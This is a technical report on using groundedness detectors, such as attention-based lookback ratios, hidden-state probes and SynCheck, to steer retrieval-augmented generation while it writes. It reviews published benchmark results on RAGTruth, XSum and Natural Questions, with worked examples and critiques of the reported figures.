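# Using Groundedness Detectors to Steer Retrieval-Augmented Generation as It Writes

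## Retrieval-augmented generation and where a detector can act

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) has a language model answer from supplied documents as well as from what it learned in training. A search component finds passages relevant to the user's question, a program adds them to the model's input, and the model writes an answer. The operator can update the documents without retraining the model, and a reader can check the answer against them. However, the method does not force the model to stay with the passages, and models regularly add names, dates and explanations that appear in none of them.

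One way to deal with this is to check each answer once it is complete. Another, which this report covers, is to check while the model is still writing. A detector runs alongside the model and scores how likely it is that the passages support a given stretch of text. A control program uses the scores to choose between alternative continuations, discard text and try again, or end the answer. This is called detector-guided decoding, where "decoding" means turning a model's probabilities into text.

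### From question to prompt to text

The term RAG comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), in which Lewis, Perez and colleagues joined a retriever to a text generator. They split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages and represented each one as a vector. The retriever computed a vector for each question and returned the passages whose vectors had the largest inner product with it. The generator then received the question and a retrieved passage joined end to end. Lewis and colleagues trained the two parts together, but Ram, Levine and colleagues showed in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) that this is optional. They left the model unchanged, put the documents in front of its input, and still measured large gains.

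Niu, Wu and colleagues used a typical prompt of this simpler kind for *RAGTruth* (2024), a corpus described below. It consists of the question, an instruction to base the response strictly on three passages, the passages, and a fixed sentence to reply with if the passages do not contain the answer. The model receives all of this as one string of tokens (words or pieces of words). Only the wording of the instruction, and any habits it learned in training, make the model give the passages more weight than its own knowledge.

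The model then writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A decoding rule picks a token, the program appends it to the text, and the model runs again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities. A common variant, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.9. Beam search extends several partial texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones.

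Even without a detector, the choice of decoding rule affects how well a text sticks to its source. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, asked human raters to judge 200 summaries per method from each of two news datasets. On CNN/Daily Mail, the raters found no factual error in 98% of the beam-search summaries, 92.5% of the greedy ones and 81.5% of the sampled ones. On XSum, where the model summarizes an article in a single sentence, the figures were 43.5%, 45% and 32%. Sampling did worst on both datasets, which is a problem for detector-guided decoding. A system that chooses among candidates (several continuations from the same starting point) needs candidates that differ, and sampling is the obvious way to get them, so part of the detector's gain only offsets the errors that sampling adds.

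An internal detector takes the model's hidden states or attention weights as its input. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, passes each token through a stack of layers and holds a vector for it at every layer, the hidden state. Inside each layer, several attention heads each spread a fixed amount of weight over the tokens so far, and these weights set how much each token contributes to the next hidden state. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a model used in many of the experiments, has 32 layers and 1,024 heads in total. One kind of internal detector, a probe, is a small classifier trained on hidden states. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the attention that each head gives to the passages with the attention it gives to the newly written words.

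### Grounded text and true text

Text is grounded if the retrieved passages support it, and ungrounded if they contradict it or do not contain it. Many papers call grounded text "faithful" and ungrounded text "hallucinated". Text of either kind may be true or false.

Suppose someone asks about a town museum, and the retriever finds an old leaflet with two sentences: "The museum opened in 1962. It closes on Mondays." The museum now closes on Tuesdays instead, and admission is free. The model answers that the museum opened in 1962, closes on Mondays and has free admission. The opening year is grounded and true. The closing day is grounded but false, because the leaflet is out of date. The free admission is true but ungrounded, because the leaflet doesn't mention prices. A perfect groundedness detector would pass the wrong closing day and flag the free admission.

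True statements that the retrieved documents don't support are not rare. When none of the retrieved documents contained the right answer to a question from the Natural Questions dataset, the system of Lewis and colleagues still answered correctly 11.8% of the time, presumably mostly from what it had learned in training. Niu and colleagues tagged ungrounded spans that might still be true, which made up 13.5% of all ungrounded spans in their corpus and about 29% of those in question answering. They counted these spans as errors anyway, arguing that models often get such details wrong and that their knowledge goes out of date. That seems right for a medical or legal service, but in a general assistant such a strict filter will delete some useful and correct sentences.

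### RAGTruth and AUROC

Most studies of these detectors need text in which people have marked the ungrounded parts, and many use the RAGTruth corpus. To build it, Niu and colleagues collected one response to each of 2,965 inputs from each of six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2).

| Task | Source material | Inputs | Responses | Responses with an ungrounded span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
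| Question answering | Everyday questions from MS MARCO, three passages each | 989 | 5,934 | 29.1% |
| Data-to-text writing | Yelp business records with up to three reviews | 1,033 | 6,198 | 68.6% |
| Summarization | CNN/Daily Mail and recent news | 943 | 5,658 | 29.8% |
| All | | 2,965 | 17,790 | 43.1% |

Two annotators marked every response independently, and a third reviewed the responses on which they differed considerably. The two agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans, so they agreed more often on whether a response contained an error than on where it was. The labels separate conflicts with the source from baseless additions, and evident cases from subtle ones. In one evident conflict, the source said the best time for ultrasound pictures was weeks 24 to 30 of pregnancy, but the response said weeks 20 to 32. In one subtle addition, the recipe listed onions and the response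 said cooked onions. Additions were far more common than conflicts.

The data-to-text figure depends partly on how annotators treated empty fields in the business records. Models often read an empty field as a "no", and the annotators counted that as ungrounded. This reading accounts for 59% of GPT-4's marked spans in that task. The models are also from 2023, so the error rates of current models may differ. The corpus is still in use. *LUMINA* (2025), a detection paper, used its 15,090 training and 2,700 test responses along with a later extension containing responses from Llama 3 8B, and *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used it as a benchmark.

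A detector outputs a score, and the usual way to grade the detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the chance that the detector scores a random grounded item above a random ungrounded one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. If three grounded sentences score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two ungrounded ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the detector orders five of the six pairs correctly (it fails on 0.4 against 0.6), so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

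AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks items, so it doesn't help in choosing a cut-off. It also pools items from many different questions. A detector could therefore earn a respectable AUROC by separating easy questions from hard ones, yet not help a system choose between two continuations of the same sentence.

### The loop

Systems for detector-guided decoding differ a good deal in detail, but nearly all of them run some version of the same cycle:

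1. The model extends the text so far with one or more continuations. Each may be a single token, a chunk (a short run of tokens, often eight), or a sentence.
2. The detector scores them.
3. The control program keeps a continuation, replaces it, goes back and has the model redo it, or stops the answer.
4. Whatever survives becomes part of the text so far, and the cycle starts again.

Step 3 can use the scores in two ways. The program can keep the highest-scoring candidate, as Chuang and colleagues do with sampled chunks. This always yields an answer, even when every candidate is ungrounded. Or the program can reject any candidate that scores below a threshold. *Synchronous Faithfulness Monitoring for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) does this sentence by sentence, backtracking at the first low score. A threshold lets the program reject every candidate,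 but it only works if a given score means roughly the same thing from one question to the next, which a detector that ranks candidates well doesn't guarantee.

The kind of detector also limits how small the unit can be. The model computes its attention weights before it picks the next token, so all possible next tokens share the same weights. As Chuang and colleagues point out, a detector built on attention therefore cannot rank single tokens and has to wait until the model has written a few.

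### Checking at the end, or shifting the probabilities

The simplest alternative is to let the model finish and then run the detector. Niu and colleagues tried this with a Llama 2 13B model they had trained on their corpus to mark ungrounded spans. For each of 450 test inputs, they took one finished response from Llama 2 7B and one from Mistral 7B. Choosing between the two at random gave a response with ungrounded text 52.4% of the time. Choosing the response with fewer flagged spans lowered this to 41.1%. Accepting only responses with no flagged spans lowered it to 19.3%, but left 122 of the 450 inputs without an answer, presumably including many of the harder ones.

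Those 122 support intervening earlier. Wu and colleagues argue that refusing a whole answer discards the part that was fine, and that revising it afterwards is resource-intensive. RAGTruth partly supports this. In question answering and summarization, its ungrounded spans cluster towards the end of the response, so the opening is often worth keeping. However, a detector that runs after the response is finished can use the complete text, and a clause that looks unsupported halfway through may turn out to be harmless.

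A different alternative has no detector at all. Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Trusting Your Evidence*, runs the model twice at each step, once with the passages and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

new logit = (1 + α) × logit with passages − α × logit without passages

When α is 0, this is ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for tests in which the document contradicts what the model learned. In their example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the model answers "Two". If the logits were 3.0 for "Two" and 2.8 for "Three" with the document, and 3.0 and 1.0 without it, setting α to 1 would give 3.0 for "Two" and 4.6 for "Three", changing the answer to "Three".

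The effect can be large. In the NQ-Swap test, researchers replace the right answer in a document with a random name and count that name as correct, so the test rewards answers that are grounded but false. On this test, LLaMA 30B's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. But the method applies the same push at every token and doesn't estimate whether the resulting sentence is supported. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) examined questions that models had already answered correctly without a passage. One was who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. Given a passage that named the right answer, Michael Gambon, ordinary decoding kept it, but context-aware decoding and two later variants that adjust the size of the push switched to Richard Harris, the first actor.

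Tao and Agrawal therefore added a gate that compares the probabilities with and without the passage at each step. If the two sets barely differ and the model is confident without the passage, the gate uses the probabilities without it. With this gate, the system rarely needed to exaggerate the difference. But Tao and Agrawal were aiming for correct answers, and an answer from the model's memory may well be ungrounded.

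### Earlier work on steering and reranking

The idea of steering a model with a separate classifier is older than its use for groundedness. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, used small classifiers for topic and sentiment. At each token they computed how the model's stored internal state would have to change for the classifier to give a higher score, nudged the state in that direction, usually three to ten times, and only then sampled. They also used the classifier to rank finished samples. They warned that steering without a check soon produces unrealistic text that merely fools the classifier, and they added terms that hold the output close to the original model's. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, left the internal state alone and multiplied probabilities:

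P(next token, given the attribute) ∝ P(next token) × P(attribute, given the text including that token)

Their classifier predicts from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have an attribute such as formality. To save time, they applied it only to the 200 most probable next tokens.

Researchers in summarization have also used automatic faithfulness judgments to rerank complete texts. Wan and colleagues recount that Falke and colleagues tried this in 2019 with models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but even the best ranker put more unfaithful summaries on top than before. Wan and colleagues reranked ten beam-search candidates with a weighted mix of faithfulness metrics, because ranking by a single metric often overfitted to it and hurt the scores on the others. On XSum, human raters judged 49.5% of the reranked summaries free of factual errors, up from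 43.5%.

A second method, lookahead, reached 56.5%. Before choosing each token, it completes the summary for each candidate token, scores the completed summaries, and adds each score to the candidate's own. This took 3 seconds per summary, compared with 0.39 for greedy decoding and 0.77 for reranking. Wan and colleagues had to complete the summaries before scoring them because the available metrics were designed for whole summaries and worked poorly on partial ones.

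## Scoring groundedness before the answer is finished

Steering generation is harder for a detector than checking a finished answer. The detector has only the text so far, which often stops mid-clause. It has to score short windows, because ungrounded text builds up while the system waits for a longer one. Each score also has to take little compute. A system that writes a 200-token answer by choosing among eight candidates for every eight tokens needs 200 scores (25 positions with eight candidates each), whereas a check at the end needs one.

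Internal detectors suit these conditions because they use attention weights and hidden states that the model already computes, and running a small classifier on them adds almost no time. How well they work on a few words of unfinished text is less clear.

### The lookback ratio

The detector of Chuang and colleagues compares two averages for each attention head. With N tokens in the context (here, the supplied documents) and t − 1 tokens generated so far, they are:

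A(context) = total attention on context tokens / N

A(new) = total attention on generated tokens / (t − 1)

lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

A ratio of 0.5 means that the head gives an average context token as much attention as an average generated one. Each step yields one ratio per head, or 1,024 in Llama 2 7B. To score a span of text, the program averages each head's ratio over the span and puts the resulting list, v, into a logistic regression:

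P(grounded) = σ(w · v + b)

Here w holds one weight per head, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To get training labels, Chuang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the ungrounded spans in Llama 2 7B's greedy answers to 1,000 summarization and 2,655 question-answering prompts. People checked GPT-4o's judgments on 70 summaries and accepted 68 of them.

Many heads have negative weights, so a higher ratio of attention to the documents in those heads lowers a span's score. When the detector moved from question answering to summarization, the 100 most positive heads alone gave an AUROC of 0.754 and the 100 most negative 0.744, compared with 0.853 for all heads. A rule that simply rejected text when the model paid less attention to the documents would therefore lose much of the signal. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the negative heads help the model stay consistent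 with what it has already written.

The ratio also depends on how much the model has written. Suppose the context has 500 tokens, and one head puts 0.6 of its attention on them and 0.4 on the generated tokens. After 20 generated tokens, the average attention per context token is 0.6/500 = 0.0012 and the average per generated token is 0.4/20 = 0.02, so the ratio is 0.0012/0.0212, or about 0.06. After 200 generated tokens, with the same split of attention, the average per generated token is 0.002 and the ratio is 0.375, more than six times as high.

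This drift does little harm when a system compares candidates at the same position, since they all follow the same number of generated tokens. It matters more with a fixed threshold, because the same score can mean different things early and late in an answer. The size of the drift in the final score is hard to predict. Real heads change how they divide their attention as the text grows, while a head that spreads it evenly over all tokens has a ratio of 0.5 at any length. Positive and negative weights may also partly cancel out. A system that uses a threshold should therefore be tested for drift, and perhaps given a different cut-off for each position.

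### Marked spans and eight-token windows

Chuang and colleagues tested their detector in two ways. In the easier test, annotations gave the start and end of each span. In the other, the program took every possible eight-token window of the text and labeled it ungrounded if it overlapped any marked error. Only the second test resembles live use, where the text has not been annotated. They ran the same tests on classifiers that use hidden states.

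| Detector | Training task | Marked spans, same task | Marked spans, other task | Windows, same task | Windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | Question answering | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.661 |
| Lookback ratios | Summarization | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.853 | 0.660 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | Question answering | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.973 | 0.577 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | Summarization | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.952 | 0.588 |

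On a new task, the lookback detector scores 0.82 to 0.85 on marked spans but only about 0.66 on windows, which means it misranks roughly one in three pairs of grounded and ungrounded windows. The hidden-state classifiers do worse on new tasks. Across the three layers in the study, they score 0.95 to 0.97 on windows from their training task but only 0.56 to 0.59 on windows from the other task, not far above guessing.

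Part of the drop arises because a window can contain seven good tokens and one bad one, or stop just before the word that makes a claim wrong. The test on marked spans may also be too easy. Its grounded examples were whole answers, or all the text before the first error or after the last one, so they probably differed from the ungrounded examples in length and position. The lookback ratio changes with position, so that difference alone could have raised the detector's score.

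The very high same-task scores on windows may also be inflated. Neighboring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so if windows from one answer ended up in both the training and test halves, the classifier was tested on near-copies of its training examples. Another result in the study fits this explanation. Chuang and colleagues trained a lookback detector for Llama 2 13B on about 2,500 questions from the training part of Natural Questions and tested it on different questions from the same dataset. It scored 0.933 on marked spans but only 0.637 on windows. The model and the selection of documents were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that new questions can lower scores about as much as a new task can. For a deployed system, about 0.65 seems a safer expectation than 0.87. Even a detector this weak improved summaries when it was used to choose among sampled chunks.

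Live use also differs from these tests because the detector, which learned from greedy answers, has to choose among sampled candidates for the same prompt. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes training the detector on both the greedy answer and several answers sampled at high temperature for each prompt. Each answer has its own label, and all the answers to a prompt go into the same training batch, so the classifier cannot succeed merely by recognizing difficult prompts.

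### Probes that score every token

A probe on hidden states can be even simpler than the lookback detector. Its usual form is

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state of one token at one layer and p is the estimated chance that the token belongs to an error. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, ran such probes during generation, reading a layer about 95% of the way through the model. They studied closed-book answers, in which the model works from memory, and had Claude 4 Sonnet label names, dates, citations and similar items with the help of web search. The probe therefore learned to find false statements rather than ungrounded ones. In the museum example, it should accept the free admission, which is true but not in the leaflet.

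On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the entropy of the model's predictions (a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens). With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct items, the probe detected 65% of the fabricated ones. Also training small additions to the model's layers raised this to 72%. Those additions can change what the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues recommend a training penalty that keeps its predictions close to the original ones.

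In a phrase such as "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, so Obeso and colleagues scored each item by its highest-scoring token. A probe may therefore flag an error only after the model has written the whole item, in which case the control program has to delete text. Probes trained on short trivia answers, even with more data, scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

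### SynCheck: internal signals plus a text checker

SynCheck, the detector of Wu and colleagues, waits for the end of each sentence and then combines up to ten measurements.

| Signal | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Lowest and average probability of the sentence's tokens |
| Entropy | Average and highest entropy of the model's predictions |
| Local intrinsic dimension | One value each from layers 15, 16 and 17, at the sentence's last token |
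| Context influence | Average divergence between predictions with and without the documents, and the number of tokens where it exceeds 3 |
| Entailment | A separate model's estimate of whether the documents support the sentence |

Local intrinsic dimension describes how the stored hidden states of labeled sentences are distributed around the hidden state of a new sentence. The value is low if a few stored states are much closer than the rest, and high if they are all about the same distance away. Untruthful sentences tend to have higher values. Wu and colleagues left this signal out for summarization and data-to-text writing, where it didn't help.

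To measure context influence, the program runs the model a second time without the documents and compares the two sets of probabilities at every token:

divergence = Σ P(token with documents) × log [P(token with documents) / P(token without documents)]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the model gives "1962" a probability of 5% without the museum leaflet and nearly 100% with it. The divergence is then about log(1/0.05), or 3.0, which is the cut-off in the table. A low value is harder to interpret, because the documents barely change the model's prediction of a word like "the" or of a fact it already knew, even if they support that fact.

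A model can also base its answer on the documents with full confidence but misinterpret them. None of the internal signals is well suited to catching this error, so Wu and colleagues added AlignScore, an existing model that compares the text of the sentence with the text of the documents. A small neural network combines all the measurements into one score.

SynCheck's AUROC, averaged over six tasks, was 0.831 on sentences from Llama 2 7B and 0.867 on sentences from Mistral 7B. Using only the lowest token probability gave about 0.62 for both models. When Wu and colleagues removed one type of signal at a time, SynCheck's score always fell, and it fell most without the entailment model. Removing context influence lowered it by 0.02 to 0.03.

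SynCheck is therefore a hybrid, but most of its performance comes from AlignScore, the part that reads text. AlignScore alone averaged 0.799 and 0.844. The rest of SynCheck added about 0.03 and 0.02 to those averages, and nothing on Mistral's summaries. The two highest scores, 0.918 and 0.972, may be inflated. They come from biographies of famous people that were labeled by another entailment model, which may well make some of the same mistakes as AlignScore. On question answering, where people marked the errors, SynCheck scored 0.833 and 0.887.

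The extra accuracy requires a second run of the model, which can happen in parallel with the first but still uses computing power. The detector also gives no score until the sentence is complete, so it suits sentence-by-sentence search but is a poor fit for intervening within a sentence.

### Why unfinished text is harder to judge

Detectors trained on complete answers can wrongly flag a partial sentence or accept one that later becomes unsupported. For example, if the source is a leaflet saying that a museum is closed on Mondays, a detector may flag "The museum is closed" just before the model adds "on Mondays". It may also accept "The museum opened in 1962", which the leaflet supports, before the model adds "and has been free ever since", which the leaflet does not support.

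Another problem is that many training sets give each answer a single label, so a long answer with one bad clause at the end is labeled ungrounded throughout, even though the earlier text is good. A detector trained on such labels may learn to detect signs that an answer will go wrong later, which is useful for deciding whether to continue but misleading for deciding whether to delete what is already there. It may also depend on averages over a whole answer, which are much noisier when computed over eight tokens.

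This problem affects some detectors more than others. In the language models discussed here, a token's hidden state doesn't depend on later tokens, so a probe that scores single tokens gets the same input during generation as afterwards. The mismatch arises when a detector combines many tokens, or when the correct label depends on words the model hasn't written yet.

Most of the direct evidence comes from related tasks. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) reports that one harmful-content classifier, ModernBERT, did well on complete responses after training on them, but clearly worse on partial ones. A monitor designed and trained for partial text performed about as well as full-response detection. This suggests that much of the loss comes from training on complete responses and can be avoided.

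*DRIFT* (2026) found a smaller effect. A detector trained on full answers to hard multiple-choice questions lost only 4.9 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) when it had the first 5% of the answer instead of all of it. However, the detector was predicting whether the model would get a closed-book question right, and the question alone gives a lot of information about that. Whether a document supports a particular clause depends far more on the clause.

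A detector can perform well on average over partial texts and still react at the wrong time. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) scored detectors at successive points in long chains of reasoning and found that strong overall scores did not guarantee sensible behavior where an error began or ended. Those points matter most for steering. If the groundedness score drops a sentence late, the system may go back to a point after the error, and if it stays low after the model has recovered, the system will throw away good text.

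### Using a second model's hidden states

Many commercial models return text but don't expose their attention weights or hidden states. Developers can instead run an open model over the same documents and answer, and build the detector on that model's internal states. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) call this open model an observer in *Grounding Probes*.

Rathmayr and colleagues use an observer model that processes the documents, the question and the finished response in one pass without generating anything. A probe averages the hidden states of the response tokens at a middle layer, reduces the average to 512 numbers, and applies logistic regression. After training on RAGTruth, the probe reached AUROCs from 0.879 with the smallest observer (Qwen2.5 3B) to 0.894 with the largest (Qwen2.5 14B). Asking the same observers whether the response contained anything unsupported gave AUROCs of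 0.418 to 0.728. That comparison used a single untuned prompt, so better wording would probably narrow the gap.

The study also shows how much pooling responses from different generators can inflate a detector's score. The best probe scored 0.894 on pooled responses from six generators, whose rates of ungrounded responses ranged from 9.3% to 55.8%. A detector scores higher on such a mixture just by recognizing the weaker generators. The probe's average was 0.857 when each generator was scored separately. Response length alone scored 0.664 on the pooled data.

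Rathmayr and colleagues' comparison of token positions is less encouraging for live use. In a smaller test, the probe scored 0.632 to 0.703 using only the state at the second-to-last response token, compared with 0.733 to 0.803 using the average over all response tokens. Using the last token of the prompt, before the response begins, it was close to guessing. The probe evidently needs a fair amount of text, and the study covers only finished responses. Scoring may also be too slow. One pass took 60 to 198 milliseconds on an A100 graphics processor, so the 200 scores in the earlier example would take at least 12 seconds one after another. An observer could store its results for the documents and process only new tokens, which should be much faster, but its accuracy on partial answers would still need testing.

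Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, score individual tokens instead. They run the open model over the answer twice, with and without the documents, and subtract one hidden state from the other:

Δh = hidden state with documents − hidden state without documents

A small Δh may mean that a token has no support, but it may also mean that an earlier part of the answer already introduced the fact. The program therefore averages Δh over the earlier answer tokens, weighted by the current token's attention to them, and subtracts this average from the current token's Δh. A small neural network then takes both the current token's Δh and the difference as input.

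With Qwen3 8B as the open model, this gave an AUROC of 0.916 for tokens in RAGTruth's question-answering responses. A final smoothing step raised it to 0.937, but that step uses the scores of later tokens, so a live system would have to drop it or keep only the half that runs forward. The relevant figure here is therefore 0.916, but even that makes the detector look better than it is, because ungrounded tokens are rare, probably around one in twenty. Average precision, which reflects how many of the flagged tokens are ungrounded, was 0.53 without smoothing.

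Chuang and colleagues argued that attention weights are more meaningful when they come from the model that wrote the text. Other results suggest that using a different model reduces performance fairly little. When Wu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to score sentences from three other models, SynCheck averaged 0.805 to 0.855, although its entailment model works the same way whichever model does the scoring. The closed-book probes of Obeso and colleagues typically scored 0.02 to 0.04 lower on another model's text, and larger detecting models did better. Unless the operator of a closed model can make it continue from a partial answer, they can use the scores only to decide when to stop or start again.

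### Newer generators

The observers are newer than the 2023 models that wrote the RAGTruth responses, and the tests of SynCheck and the lookback detector also used models of that age. However, the stronger version of Obeso and colleagues' probe scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on three models, including Mistral Small 24B, from January 2025. This is some evidence that internal signals persist in later models, but the test concerned facts from memory and provides little evidence about retrieved documents.

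When Rathmayr and colleagues held out one generator at a time from training, AUROC fell by at most about 0.02, though the held-out generator was always as old as the others. A larger worry is that better generators make fewer errors, so a larger share of a detector's flags will be wrong. Suppose a detector catches 70% of ungrounded sentences and wrongly flags 10% of grounded ones. If 500 of 1,000 sentences are ungrounded, it flags 350 of them and 50 grounded ones. If only 100 are ungrounded, it flags 70 of them and 90 grounded ones, so most of its interventions are mistakes. The observer probe has this weakness. Its F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right, was 0.763 over all generators but only about 0.40 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where roughly one response in ten was ungrounded.

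## Choosing among sampled chunks

A simple way to use a detector during generation is to sample several short continuations, score them and keep the best one. Chuang and colleagues did this with their lookback detector and called the method Lookback Lens Guided Decoding. It leaves the model unchanged and needs no threshold.

### The procedure

The program starts from the documents, the instruction and whatever the model has written so far. From this prefix it samples k chunks independently. In the main experiments k was eight, and each chunk was eight tokens long. For every candidate, the program averages the lookback ratios over the chunk to get a list v, the detector F turns this list into a score, and the program keeps the chunk with the highest score:

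chosen chunk = the candidate C(j) with the largest F(v(j)), for j = 1, ..., k

If four candidates score 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6, the program appends the third, discards the others and samples four new chunks to follow it. It repeats this until the model ends its answer or reaches the length limit.

The detector can only help if the candidates differ. Chuang and colleagues sampled with a nucleus threshold of 0.95 and a temperature of 0.9. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, and values below 1 make likely tokens even more likely. Unlike *FUDGE*, the method ignores each chunk's probability under the model when choosing among them, so an awkward chunk beats a fluent one if its lookback score is slightly higher. The only safeguard is that every candidate was sampled from the model.

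### Why the score cannot rank single tokens

All possible next tokens share one set of attention weights. If the text so far is "The museum opened in", the lookback ratios are the same whether the model continues with "1962" or "1926", so the detector gives both the same score. The ratios start to differ only at the next step, when the model takes the chosen token as input.

All candidates start from the same prefix, so the ratios for their first token are identical, and the detector can distinguish them only by the other seven steps. By the published formula, a chunk's last token has no effect on that chunk's score, because the model hasn't processed it yet. Two candidates that differ only in their last token therefore tie, even if one ends with the wrong digit of a year. The error can affect the next chunk's scores, but by then the program has already appended the chunk containing it.

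*Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) avoids this limit by scoring the source documents instead of the continuations. A classifier uses the current attention weights to estimate which document tokens the model is drawing on, and the program adjusts the next-token probabilities accordingly.

### An invented amount of money

One example from Chuang and colleagues comes from the XSum news dataset. The article is about a Forbes list of musicians' earnings. It says that Beyoncé's 95 shows brought in an average of $2.4m per city and that Taylor Swift came second with an estimated $64m. With greedy decoding, Llama 2 7B wrote that Beyoncé had earned an estimated $100m (£64m) in the past year, a figure that isn't in the article. With the detector choosing, the model was offered similar figures at two points:

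| Text so far | Candidate continuation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "According to Forbes, Beyonce" | "had the biggest year of her career in terms" | 0.99 |
| | "came in first place on their list of highest" | 0.97 |
| | "earned an estimated $30m (£" | 0.65 |
| After the $2.4m per city | A clause crediting her endorsements and surprise album, then the start of a sentence on Taylor Swift | 0.94 |
| | A clause putting her total earnings at $80m | 0.12 |
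| | A clause putting her total earnings at $100m | 0.05 |

The program rejected all three low-scoring candidates, each of which contains an invented amount. The $30m candidate scored 0.65, so a system that accepted anything above 0.5 would have accepted it. The program rejected it only because better candidates were available. The final summary avoids the error by leaving out Beyoncé's total earnings rather than correcting the amount.

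The winning text may not be fully supported either. It continues "in terms of earnings", but the printed part of the article only calls the year the biggest of her career. RAGTruth's annotators might have called this mild addition subtle.

### Results with Llama 2 7B

Chuang and colleagues trained the detector on only the 1,000 CNN/Daily Mail summaries and tested the system on three tasks:

- **XSum:** The model summarized 1,000 articles, and GPT-4o judged whether each summary contained anything the article didn't support. This is the same task as in training, but with different articles.
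- **Natural Questions:** The model answered 2,655 questions from three documents, with the relevant one in the middle. The score is the share of responses in which a correct answer appears.
- **MT-Bench:** The model wrote the second reply in a conversation whose first reply came from GPT-3.5. GPT-4o rated 50 replies from 1 to 10 for faithfulness to the conversation, and GPT-4 separately rated the overall quality of replies on the same scale.

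Chuang and colleagues also ran the procedure with other detectors in place of the lookback detector. Two were entailment models. The researchers trained one on the same small dataset as the lookback detector. The other was a public model from Vectara, trained on roughly 731,000 examples from fact-checking and paraphrase-detection datasets.

| Detector choosing the chunks | XSum, correct | Natural Questions, correct | MT-Bench, faithfulness | MT-Bench, quality |
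|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 49.0% | 71.2% | 6.08 | 5.10 |
| Lookback ratios | 58.6% | 74.2% | 6.27 | 5.10 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 47.5% | 73.9% | 5.65 | 5.16 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 48.9% | 73.0% | 5.71 | 5.06 |
| Hidden states, layer 32 | 48.3% | 73.9% | 5.49 | 4.91 |
| Entailment, small training set | 44.1% | 72.5% | 5.72 | 4.99 |
| Entailment, 731,000 examples | 59.0% | 74.2% | 6.12 | 5.03 |

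On XSum, the number of faulty summaries fell from 510 to 414 per 1,000, a reduction of 18.8%. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as 9.6%, which is actually the difference in percentage points. Later papers, such as *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), repeat the abstract's figure.

Even a detector with an AUROC of about 0.66 on short windows from a new task can achieve this, partly because small improvements add up over a summary. If a summary consisted of eight independent chunks and had a 49% chance of being free of errors, each chunk would have about an 8.5% chance of containing an error. Lowering that to 6.5% would raise the share of correct summaries to about 58.6%.

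Each score comes from a single run. With 1,000 articles, the XSum gain is a little over four times its standard error (the typical size of chance variation in such a difference), so it's unlikely to be luck. The Natural Questions gain is about two and a half times its standard error, but that score doesn't measure groundedness directly, since a response that names the right person and adds invented details still counts as correct. The MT-Bench gain of 0.19 points over 50 conversations is too small to say much about.

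The comparison also lacks a run that picks chunks at random. If sampling adds errors here, as it did for Wan and colleagues, random choice would have scored below 49%, and the lookback detector contributes more than 9.6 points. In that case, the hidden-state classifiers, which scored close to greedy decoding, may also have offset some of the added errors.

### The length of a chunk

Longer chunks give the detector more text to judge, but the program gets fewer chances to choose, and a long chunk is more likely to mix supported and unsupported text. Chuang and colleagues repeated the experiment with chunks of four and sixteen tokens:

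| Detector | XSum, 4 tokens | XSum, 8 | XSum, 16 | Natural Questions, 4 tokens | Natural Questions, 8 | Natural Questions, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 53.2% | 58.6% | 57.7% | 75.4% | 74.2% | 74.3% |
| Entailment, 731,000 examples | 57.3% | 59.0% | 62.1% | 73.7% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 47.6% | 47.5% | 51.2% | 75.0% | 73.9% | 72.5% |

"Lookback Lens" concludes that the improvements are consistent across chunk lengths and that the length needs little tuning. Its detector beat greedy decoding at every length, but the gain on XSum was 4.2 points with four-token chunks and 9.6 with eight-token chunks, so a poor choice of length can lose more than half of the benefit. Very short chunks may do worse because the first step is the same for every candidate and makes up a quarter of the average over four tokens. On Natural Questions, though, four-token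 chunks worked best, perhaps because the answers are often short names or dates.

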